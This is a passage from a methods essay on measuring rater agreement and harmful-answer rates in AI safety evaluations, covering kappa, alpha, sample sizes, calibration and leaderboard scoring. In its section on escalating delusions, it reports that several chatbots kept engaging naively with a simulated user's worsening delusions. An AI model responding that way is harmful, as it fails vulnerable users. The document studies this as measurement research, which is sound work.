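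With so few harmful answers, even the interval is approximate. *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (2022) found that the usual intervals for alpha have substantial drawbacks in small samples. It proposed a jackknife, which recalculates alpha with each item left out in turn, and found that its intervals contained the true value almost as often as they should.

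Krippendorff's sample-size rule, adapted from Bloch and Kraemer, is for checking whether two coders' alpha exceeds a chosen minimum. If p is the share of labels in the rarest category and z is 1.645 for the 5% significance level, the number of items needed is

N = 2z² × [(1 + α)(3 − α) / (4p(1 − p)(1 − α)) − α]

where α is the minimum. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules* gives 139 items for a minimum of 0.800 and 81 for a minimum of 0.667, when coders use four categories equally often. If only 2% of labels are "harmful", the formula gives 1,363 for a minimum of 0.800. A second rule in the same guide asks for enough items to expect five chance agreements in each category. With 2% of labels harmful, chance agreement on "harmful" is 0.02 × 0.02, so this takes 12,500 answers.

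Neither rule helps when the raters' agreement is below the minimum. A larger sample would only show more clearly that the careful raters' kappa on the safe model is below 0.800.

Evaluators can plan how many answers to rate if they first have a rough estimate of the harmful rate, for instance from an automated judge. At a fixed harmful rate, rating more answers narrows the confidence interval for kappa. AgreeStat's *Cohen's Kappa Paradoxes Make Sample Size Calculation Impossible* shows that, at every sample size, some pattern of ratings by two raters gives Fleiss's kappa a standard error above 0.31. But this result describes the worst pattern at each sample size, and in those patterns the rare label becomes rarer as the sample grows.

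### Oversampling suspected harm

An automated judge can also help raters focus on more informative answers. Suppose a model has given 10,000 answers, 2% of them harmful, and the judge performs as Claude Haiku did in the audit described earlier, catching 93% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagging 3.5% of the safe ones. The judge flags 529 answers, of which 186 are harmful. The evaluator draws one random sample from the flagged answers and another from the rest, and gives both to raters without telling them which answers were flagged.

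Each rated answer then counts in proportion to the number of answers it represents. If the evaluator takes 100 answers from each group, a flagged answer represents about 5 answers and an unflagged one about 95. Without these weights, kappa would be 0.73, because the sample has a much higher share of harmful answers than the model's normal output. Weighting brings it back to 0.33.

| How to choose 200 answers | Harmful answers expected | 95% interval for weighted kappa |
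|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 0.04–0.61 |
| 100 flagged, 100 unflagged | 35 | 0.10–0.56 |
| 46 flagged, 154 unflagged | 16 | 0.12–0.53 |

The last split gives the narrowest interval for kappa, about as narrow as a random sample of 390 answers would. It still spends most of the ratings on unflagged answers because most of the raters' own false alarms occur there. An evaluator who mainly wants to study disagreements about harmful answers would do better with the even split. (The table assumes that the raters and the judge err independently. If the same answers fool both, the gain will be different.)

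Oversampling can't remove the prevalence effect, because the weights restore the model's real harmful rate. It also leaves the estimate sensitive to harm that the judge missed. In the even split, one harmful answer in the unflagged group would add almost one percentage point to the estimated harmful rate.

Selecting prompts is riskier than selecting answers. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, chose the test questions on which AI systems' earlier scores had differed most. In a pilot with 15 systems, this raised the variance between systems from 0.0027 to 0.6958. A harm test built this way might separate models well, but its rates of harmful answers would describe the selected prompts, not the original set.

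### Separating answers, raters and noise

A mixed-effects model gives separate estimates of the two things that can lower a coefficient, answers that are alike and raters who disagree. In its simplest form, it treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + answer effect + rater effect + residual

The answer effect is how much worse than average an answer is, the rater effect is how strict a rater is, and the residual is everything else. The software estimates the variance of each effect. An evaluator can fit the statistical model separately to each rated model's ratings and compare the variances.

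For the careful raters, who are equally strict, scoring harmful as 1 and safe as 0 gives:

| Harmful rate | Answer variance | Residual variance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.189 | 0.060 | 0.76 |
| 2% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.33 |

Kappa is the answer variance divided by the total variance. It is lower for the safe model because the answer variance is almost thirteen times smaller, while the residual has only halved. If the residual had grown, the evaluator would have reason to look for confusing answers or careless raters. But with binary labels the residual also changes with the harmful rate, so it doesn't measure rater quality alone.

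Generalizability theory uses these variances to predict how reliable a different design would be. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) applies the idea to ratings of dialogues. If k raters score each answer and the evaluator averages their scores,

reliability of the average = answer variance / [answer variance + (rater variance + residual variance) / k]

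In the Appen results, alpha describes the reliability of a single rating, but each answer in the first batch had about 16 ratings. If alpha behaves like a ratio of variances, the average of 16 ratings has a reliability of 0.86 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, using its lower published alpha of 0.280. For GPT-5, with an alpha of 0.276 and 12 ratings per answer, the average has a reliability of 0.82. The panels' average scores may therefore distinguish between each model's answers quite well, even though one person's scores do not.

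That formula should include rater variance when the level of the score matters, as it does for a harmful rate. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on generalizability theory for ratings by language models, distinguishes this absolute error from relative error, which includes only what changes the order of the answers. For example, a rater who is equally strict with every answer raises the harmful rate without changing the order.

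When each rater scores an answer only once, the residual also mixes a rater's consistent harshness toward certain answers with inconsistency on the day of rating. To separate the two, some raters must score the same answers again later.

These statistical models need enough responses flagged as harmful. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), three raters scored advice about diabetes. The researchers fitted mixed-effects models to the quality scores, but they only tabulated the safety flags because there were so few. The safest language models will often receive too few flags as well.

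Anand applied the theory to whole AI systems, using 350,000 scores from nine automated judges on a scale from 0 to 5. Leaving out repeated runs, the error in comparing systems is

error variance = V(system × question) / n + V(system × judge) / j + V(remainder) / (nj)

for n questions and j judges. The middle term, which reflects judges favouring different systems, does not shrink with more questions. With one judge, reliability on the benchmark MT-Bench could never exceed 0.60, or 0.80 when Anand counted only the six current judges. The scores were for general quality, but an automated harm judge that trusts apologetic models would cause the same trouble, and adding prompts would not help.

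When Anand kept only ten leading models, the share of variance due to differences between systems fell to between 1.9% and 4.2% on three of the four sets of questions. This is restriction of range again, now among models instead of answers. Anand prefers to report the smallest difference that the test could detect, which depends on the error alone and so doesn't get worse merely because the models are similar. The uncertainty in that figure was only about 7%, compared with over 100% for the variance between systems. Evaluators comparing harmful rates should also report the smallest detectable difference.

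### More answers or more raters?

An evaluator with a fixed budget can collect one rating for each of many answers or many ratings for each of a few. Much of the recent work on this choice simulates evaluations by resampling real ratings.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, examined what happens when analysts ignore that the same people rate many items. One of their datasets has 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people. They created two artificial systems, one that matched the human ratings and one with 30% of its ratings scrambled, and tested whether the better one scored better. They ran the test both by resampling whole raters, so that a strict rater stayed strict throughout, and by drawing raters separately for each conversation.

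With 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the measure, the p-value was 0.045 in an analysis that tracked raters and 0.019 in one that did not. The lower p-value overstates the evidence because a few unusual raters can affect many items. The effect was larger for social media comments that the same raters had labelled in batches of 20. Tracking raters there raised the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. Evaluators should therefore publish an anonymous rater identifier with each rating, and their intervals should account for the sampling of both raters and answers.

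Advice conflicts on how many raters each item needs. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, say that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 per item could be worthwhile. But *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings were more stable when each document was rated once than when half as many documents were each rated twice.

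Much of the conflict comes from what each evaluation measures. Pandita, Korn and colleagues compared several measures on the same data in *Forest vs Tree* (2025). For the safety conversations, a test of agreement with the majority vote needed 1,000 ratings and worked best with one rating per conversation. A test that compared the full distribution of opinions needed only 500 ratings, but with 80 per conversation. These simulations concern systems that output ratings, so they apply more directly to checking automated judges than to measuring how often a chatbot gives harmful answers.

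For a harmful rate, more answers give a more precise estimate, but on a very safe model it may be an estimate of the wrong number. Suppose the evaluator can afford 1,000 ratings from people as accurate as the careful raters, and the true harmful rate is 2%:

| Design | Harmful rate reported, on average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 answers, one rating each | 4.7% | 0.7 points |
| 200 answers, majority of five ratings | 2.0% | 1.0 points |

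With single ratings, false alarms more than double the apparent rate. A majority vote removes nearly all of these false alarms if raters err independently. If they all fall on the same tenth of the safe answers, as in the earlier example, a majority vote of five raters still gives an apparent rate of about 3.6%. Extra raters can't correct a mistake that most of them share, but expert labels on a calibration set can reveal it.

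A third rating also lets researchers check the assumptions behind a coefficient. Guggenmoos-Holzmann describes a pathologist who judged 70 prostate biopsies three times each. Kappa was 0.79, but its assumption about guessing did not fit the data, a problem that two ratings per biopsy would not have revealed. A model without that assumption estimated systematic agreement at 0.65, with a large standard error of 0.20.

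Collecting repeated ratings from the same automated judge is a poor substitute for adding raters. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item by one model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings, because the model kept making the same mistakes.

The right split depends on the material, so *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends estimating the variances in a small pilot before choosing a design. For harm labels, the pilot should include at least one very safe model, because otherwise it will underestimate how many answers such a model needs.

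### A minimal report

The count of each pattern of labels is the most useful thing to publish, since readers can calculate any coefficient from it. Papers should also report observed agreement and a chance-corrected coefficient together. *Protection Is Not One Event* reports both for its coding categories. On one category, annotators agreed more often than on the main category (95.8% against 89.8%), but kappa was lower (0.72 against 0.87).

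The table below is for an invented model. Ten raters labelled a random sample of 1,000 answers, two raters per answer, without knowing which model had written them. They also labelled 400 calibration answers, 100 of them harmful.

| Item | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Both raters harmful / split / both safe | 17 / 61 / 922 answers |
| Share of labels that are "harmful" | 4.75% |
| Harmful rate, corrected for calibration errors | 2.0% (0.0–4.0%) |
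| Observed agreement on harm | 93.9% |
| Agreement on harmful answers | 0.36 (0.23–0.48) |
| Agreement on safe answers | 0.97 |
| Alpha for harm, nominal distance, refusals counted as safe | 0.33 (0.20–0.45) |
| Both raters refused / split / both engaged | 560 / 40 / 400 answers |
| Alpha for refusal | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) |
| Alpha for harm when both say the model engaged | 0.32 (0.18–0.46) |
| Variance from answers / raters / residual | 0.0147 / 0.0005 / 0.0300 |
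| Sensitivity and specificity on calibration answers | 0.90 and 0.97 |
| Alpha on calibration answers | 0.76 |

The raters agree well about refusals and label the calibration answers accurately, but they seldom confirm each other's harmful labels for this model. Differences in strictness between raters explain very little of the disagreement. The corrected harmful rate is (4.75% − 3%) / 0.87, or about 2%, where 4.75% is the uncorrected rate, 3% is the false-alarm rate, and 0.87 is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Most of the uncertainty in the corrected rate comes from the calibration set, so adding safe calibration answers would help more than rating the same number of extra answers from the model.

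## What can a reliability figure in a safety evaluation certify?

A reliability figure can certify that a particular panel labelled a particular set of answers consistently, as measured by the chosen coefficient. The figure alone does not show that the raters were careful, that they can recognise harm, that they will do as well on the next model, or that the published rate of harmful answers is right, though readers often infer these things from it.

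### Low alpha and careless raters

Research on chatbots and psychosis shows that low alpha can occur even when raters are not careless. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a simulated user who slowly develops delusions. Four trained psychology students scored how far each reply recognised the problem, from 1 (naive engagement with the user's claims) to 4 (a stable clinical view).

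Alpha was 0.76 over all the replies. For single models it ranged from 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to below zero for Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those four models stayed at stage 1 throughout, by the raters' median score. Sterna and colleagues report that the raters agreed more about these models than about any others, and attribute the negative alphas to the lack of real variation.

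When nearly all the scores are the same, a few stray ones are enough to make the reliability coefficient very low. Here the uniform behaviour was unsafe rather than safe, since the four models handled the user badly.

Comparing raters with one another is a better way to find a problem with one of them. One student gave an average score of 2.47, while the other three averaged between 2.09 and 2.21. That student's weighted kappa with each of the others was about 0.69, compared with 0.91 to 0.95 among the other three. Even so, this suggests that the student read the scale more strictly or more leniently than the others, not necessarily that they were careless.

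Poor instructions can also lower alpha. The students flagged replies that told the user to stop talking to the chatbot and see a professional. Alpha for this flag was 0.17 because the students interpreted it differently. Sterna and colleagues replaced it with two narrower definitions, and two coders applied them to a sample of 43 replies. They agreed on 95% of replies for advice to step away from the chatbot (kappa 0.90) and on 84% for advice to seek professional help (kappa 0.68).

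### When raters disagree on principle

Careful raters with the same instructions can also disagree because they have different views of what a safe answer is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 answers to invented mental-health prompts, 90 each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then scored each answer on eight five-point scales without knowing which model had written it.

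Alpha was 0.147 across all eight scales and lowest, at −0.203, on the scale for how clearly an answer stated the limits of what an AI can do. In interviews, one psychiatrist (Rater C) reported giving high marks only to answers that reminded the user they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another (Rater A) was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Reading the answers more carefully would not have resolved this disagreement, because the two raters applied different standards.

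Alpha is negative mainly because the raters used different parts of the scale. If one rater gave every answer a 4 and another gave every answer a 2, alpha would be about −1, even though neither had ranked any answer above another. Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha as a sign that when one rater scored high, the others systematically scored low. But Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, so C's scores barely varied.

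They also go too far in concluding that better measurement can't resolve such disagreements. The psychiatrists had to use one scale to judge both whether an answer reminds the user that it comes from an AI and whether it should have to. Raters could easily record the first as a fact, and the evaluator can decide the second as a matter of policy and publish the decision.

The harm results are harder to interpret because Jafari and colleagues first describe 5 as the best score on every scale, but later write that higher scores on the two harm scales mean more harm. Rater C averaged 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood. If high scores meant more harm, C would have considered nearly every answer extremely dangerous. It seems more likely that 5 meant safe. In that case, C was the most lenient rater on harm, and the alphas of about zero on both scales are partly due to scores bunching near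 the top.

The average distance between each rating and the mean rating for that answer is better evidence of real disagreement, because it is not corrected for chance. It was 0.598 points for answers that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.461 for answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.02 to 0.26. So the psychiatrists probably did disagree more about suicide, where a mistake would matter most.

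Groups of raters can differ too. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) used a dataset in which 112 people from ten race and gender groups each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. Earlier work on these ratings found that White men were more likely to call a conversation safe, while Latinx and multiracial raters were more likely to call one unsafe. Two panels drawn from different groups might therefore rate different shares of the conversations as harmful, even if the raters within each panel agreed closely.

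Balancing raters by demographic group would not remove all such differences. Movva and colleagues measured the correlation between each person's ratings and GPT-4's. The standard deviation of these correlations was 0.107 over everyone and between 0.075 and 0.132 within the groups, so people in the same group often differed as much as people in general. Some of the disagreement with GPT-4 was about policy, as it was among the psychiatrists. Most people chose unsafe for 27 conversations that GPT-4 rated safe. In 17 of these, the user asked for advice and the chatbot answered innocuously.

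### High agreement without detection

*What Counts as Attack Success?* reports counts of each evaluator's mistakes, which let us test directly whether high agreement means that raters can spot harm. A human labelled 48 of 1,040 answers harmful, and eight automated evaluators judged the same answers. We can calculate three evaluators' agreement with the human from those counts. The last row is for an imaginary rater who marks everything safe.

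| Evaluator | Harmful answers caught, out of 48 | Agreement with the human | AC1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 97.8% | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 97.4% | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 92.3% | 0.91 | 0.21 |
| Everything marked safe | 0 | 95.4% | 0.95 | 0.00 |

OpenAI Moderation missed almost three-quarters of the harmful answers and still had an AC1 of 0.91. Marking everything safe would have scored higher. AC1 also hardly separates Llama Guard 3 from the HarmBench classifier, although one caught 45 harmful answers and the other only 27. (These results depend on one person's labels, and some of the "misses" reflect a different definition of harm.)

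The same is true of AC2 and human panels. The published AC2 of 0.964 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 is only about 0.04 higher than randomly shuffled ratings would score.

Raters can only demonstrate that they recognise harm if the sample contains harmful answers. If it contains four and a rater catches them all, the 95% confidence interval for the rater's sensitivity still runs from 40% to 100%.

### From one model to the next

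In *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), nine US English speakers and nine Mexican Spanish speakers rated answers in their own language from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni. Reliability changed with the rated model for both panels, as it did in the Appen studies. The paper reports ordinal alpha and AC2 with quadratic weights, whereas the Appen papers don't specify their coefficients.

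| Answers | Alpha, English | Alpha, Spanish | AC2, English | AC2, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four models | 0.785 | 0.670 | 0.908 | 0.916 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.574 | 0.468 | 0.974 | 0.964 |
| GPT-5 | 0.398 | 0.321 | 0.951 | 0.961 |

An evaluator who approved the English panel because it scored 0.785 would not have expected it to score 0.398 on GPT-5. Measured by AC2, however, both panels scored higher on GPT-5 than on the models as a whole.

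Combining the ratings from both languages lowers alpha to 0.533, below the figure for either panel. That shouldn't normally happen if each answer is treated as a separate item, because combining two sets of answers adds variation without adding disagreement. The analysis therefore probably treated an English answer and its Spanish counterpart as one item. If so, the 0.533 mixes differences between the panels with differences between the answers and isn't evidence that the two cultures disagree about harm.

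The psychiatrists' ratings also suggest that reliability does not transfer between models, this time using a measure that isn't corrected for chance. Which model they disagreed about most depended on what they were rating. It was GPT-5 for the limits of AI, with an average distance from the mean of 0.92 points, Grok-4 for empathy (0.68) and Claude for the severity of harm (0.55). Jafari and colleagues warn that reliability estimates from one model may not apply to another.

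### From labels to harmful rates

Reliable labels can still give the wrong harmful rate, because missed harm and false alarms rarely cancel out. The careful raters from earlier sections (sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.97) report 4.7% for a model with a true harmful rate of 2%, and 46.5% for one with a true rate of 50%. They would report 3% for a model that was never harmful and 81.3% for one that was harmful 90% of the time.

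These raters overstate the harmful rate of any model whose true rate is below about 23% and understate it above that. The relative error is largest for very safe models. A model with a 0.5% harmful rate is four times as safe as one with a 2% rate, but the labels make it look only slightly safer (3.4% against 4.7%).

Kappa doesn't show the size or direction of the error in the reported harmful rate. A more lenient pair of raters might have a sensitivity of 0.73 and a specificity of 0.995. On a model with a true harmful rate of 10%, both pairs have a kappa of 0.66, but the careful pair reports 11.7% and the lenient pair 7.8%.

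Something similar may have happened with real panels. In the Appen follow-up, 19.1% of the ratings for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were above 1, and AC2 was 0.962. The English panel in *Same Model, Different Weakness* had a similar AC2 for the same model, 0.974, but the published rate was 11.3%. For GPT-5, the rate was 26.6% in the follow-up and 18.1% in the other study. Both studies paired text-only prompts with prompts containing images across 363 scenarios, probably the same ones, and they seem to use the same cutoff. Differences in the panels or in the models' answers could explain the gap, but nobody could have predicted it from the agreement figures.

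The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It rearranges the earlier formula for the share of answers that a rater marks harmful:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This correction turns the careful raters' 4.7% back into 2%. Hayes and Krippendorff hold that researchers can trust conclusions from coded data only after demonstrating the data's reliability. That requirement is too strict for a harmful rate, because the corrected rate is right even though the careful raters' kappa on this model is only 0.33.

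But the correction works only if the evaluator knows the error rates, and for a safe model the evaluator must know them very precisely. If the evaluator assumed a specificity of 0.98 instead of 0.97, the corrected rate would be 3.1%, and at 0.96 it would be 0.9%. The same mistakes would move the estimate for a model with a 50% harmful rate by less than one percentage point.

The error rates must also come from the right model. The HarmBench classifier's results for two Llama models show what can go wrong otherwise:

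| Rated model | Harmful by human label | Flagged by the classifier | Corrected with pooled error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.2% | 4.4% | 6.9% |
| Llama-3 | 5.0% | 1.9% | 2.4% |

The classifier missed 5 of Llama-2's 22 harmful answers but 16 of Llama-3's 26. Fourteen of those 16 were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or reviews. If we correct each model's harm rate using a single sensitivity and specificity calculated from both models' answers, the gap between the models grows from 2.5 points to 4.5, although the human labels show a slightly higher harm rate for Llama-3. The correction made the comparison worse because the classifier's error rates differed between the models.

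### A correct rate can still mislead

Even if an evaluator has solved all of these problems and has a correct rate for every model, the rates may be too similar to compare, or may combine several kinds of behaviour. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, found both problems in HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that combines five safety tests into one score.

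Four of the five tests seem to measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. On three of them, the 81 models passed between 92% and 94% of items on average, which left little room to distinguish them. Label errors could matter a lot at that level. Two automated judges score every answer, and in the audit an answer passed only if both gave it full marks. If each judge independently marked down 3% of safe answers, a perfectly safe model would pass only about 94% of items.

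The fourth test, HarmBench, had an average pass rate of 67%, which left enough variation to study. Stewart and colleagues checked whether a single underlying tendency to refuse could explain which models passed which items. They fitted statistical models to most of the results and used them to predict the rest. The best statistical model with one tendency had a prediction error of 0.322 (log-loss, where lower is better). A statistical model with three tendencies, one each for direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text, had an error of 0.258.

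Copyright was the clearest misfit. Whether a model reproduces a protected text depends heavily on whether it memorised that text, which has little to do with whether the model would help someone make a weapon. After the copyright items were removed, separating direct requests from longer scenarios still improved predictions, but by much less (0.278 against 0.293).

Stewart and colleagues also compared OpenAI and Anthropic models. When they matched models with similar overall scores, 13 of the 398 items still favoured one developer. That fell to one item when they matched models separately on each of the three types of request. The comparison included only 21 OpenAI models and 11 from Anthropic, so this is suggestive at best.

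The single score is still useful. AIMS's *HarmBench* page, from a Stanford group that studies AI measurement, analyses the same leaderboard data using a statistical model with one ability per AI model and one difficulty per item. Given a pass and a failure from results held back for testing, the statistical model assigns the pass a higher probability of success 92% of the time. A single scale therefore captures most of the pattern, even if it hides differences that matter for particular harms. AIMS also lists HarmBench as saturated, while Stewart and colleagues treat it as the only one of the four tests that isn't, so the term evidently has no settled meaning.

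### Where the cutoffs come from

Many papers judge a coefficient against a fixed cutoff. Krippendorff's textbook on content analysis recommends relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.800 and drawing only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.800. These numbers began as the reporting policy of a 1969 study of violence on television. Landis and Koch (1977) proposed the other common scale, which calls a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They introduced the bands for an example about diagnosing multiple sclerosis and admitted that the divisions were arbitrary.

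Neither set of cutoffs came from evidence about how much disagreement a safety decision can tolerate. The verbal labels also aren't consistent between papers. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* calls its agreement "low", but its kappa of 0.32 is "fair" on the Landis and Koch scale.

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) objects to using the Landis and Koch bands for automated judges and proposes three minimum values for alpha instead: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety, bias, fairness and risk, and 0.80 for scores that decide deployment, compliance or regulatory reports. It is sensible to require more reliability when more is at stake, but a fixed minimum requires raters to be far more accurate when the model they rate is safe. The table shows how often raters with a sensitivity of 0.90 could wrongly flag a safe answer and still reach Caban's two higher minimums.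 It uses the earlier formula for kappa, which is nearly equal to alpha in large samples.

| Harmful rate | False alarms allowed for 0.70 | False alarms allowed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.4% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 0.13% | 0.06% |

The careful raters, who wrongly flag 3% of safe answers, would reach a reliability of 0.70 only on models with harmful rates between about 13% and 68%, and would not reach 0.80 on any model. A developer who made a model safer could therefore lose the right to publish its harm labels, even if the same raters worked just as well. Adding some answers from a more dangerous model to the sample would restore that right.

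A minimum alpha of 0.70 in the Appen follow-up would accept the labels for GPT-4o and both Qwen models but reject those for the other five, including the most and least harmful models. A minimum AC2 would have the opposite problem, because almost any panel could reach it on a safe enough model.

Caban argues that when raters miss the minimum, the evaluator should conclude that the thing they are measuring needs a better definition. That fits the psychiatrists' scale for the limits of AI. It doesn't fit the four chatbots that never recognised the user's psychosis, about which the raters agreed almost completely. (Caban also cites the psychiatrists' alpha of −0.203 without mentioning that it belongs to one scale out of eight.)

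A minimum kappa or alpha makes sense when someone will use the individual labels, for instance to train a classifier or to pick out a model's harmful answers.

### What papers and rules ask for

Caban also surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks. Caban counts 26 that gave no chance-corrected measure of agreement and, separately, five that published only raw percentages, so 31 papers lacked a chance-corrected figure.

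This shouldn't be read as the share of papers that neglected reliability, because Caban chose the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, and five of the 55 had no ratings to report on. Others, such as the SWE-bench and OSWorld benchmark papers, score results with fixed rules. Caban accepts that reliability is undefined for a fixed rule but still counts these papers among the 26.

The count is fairly reliable. Caban and three language models independently coded all 55 papers, and their alpha was 0.834 for which coefficient, if any, each paper used. Their alpha for whether the paper used it properly was only 0.536, below Caban's minimum for exploratory work. Caban judged that 80% of the papers had a missing, unsuitable or incomplete measure, but the four coders' figures ranged from 61% to 84%.

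Red-teaming studies often have no human raters to compare. Of the 76 papers reviewed in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, 13 used human annotation, 39 used classifiers, and 35 used language models as judges (some used more than one method).

Caban wants evaluation documents to have a required reliability field, and notes that EvalCards, a template for describing evaluation methods, doesn't have one yet. Official guidance uses broader terms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists "valid and reliable" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI in its 2023 risk management framework, but "reliable" there means that a system performs as required, not that raters agree. Under the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, evaluations should have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An auditor could reasonably request agreement figures under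 those headings, but the terms don't specify which coefficient to publish or whether to calculate it separately for each model.
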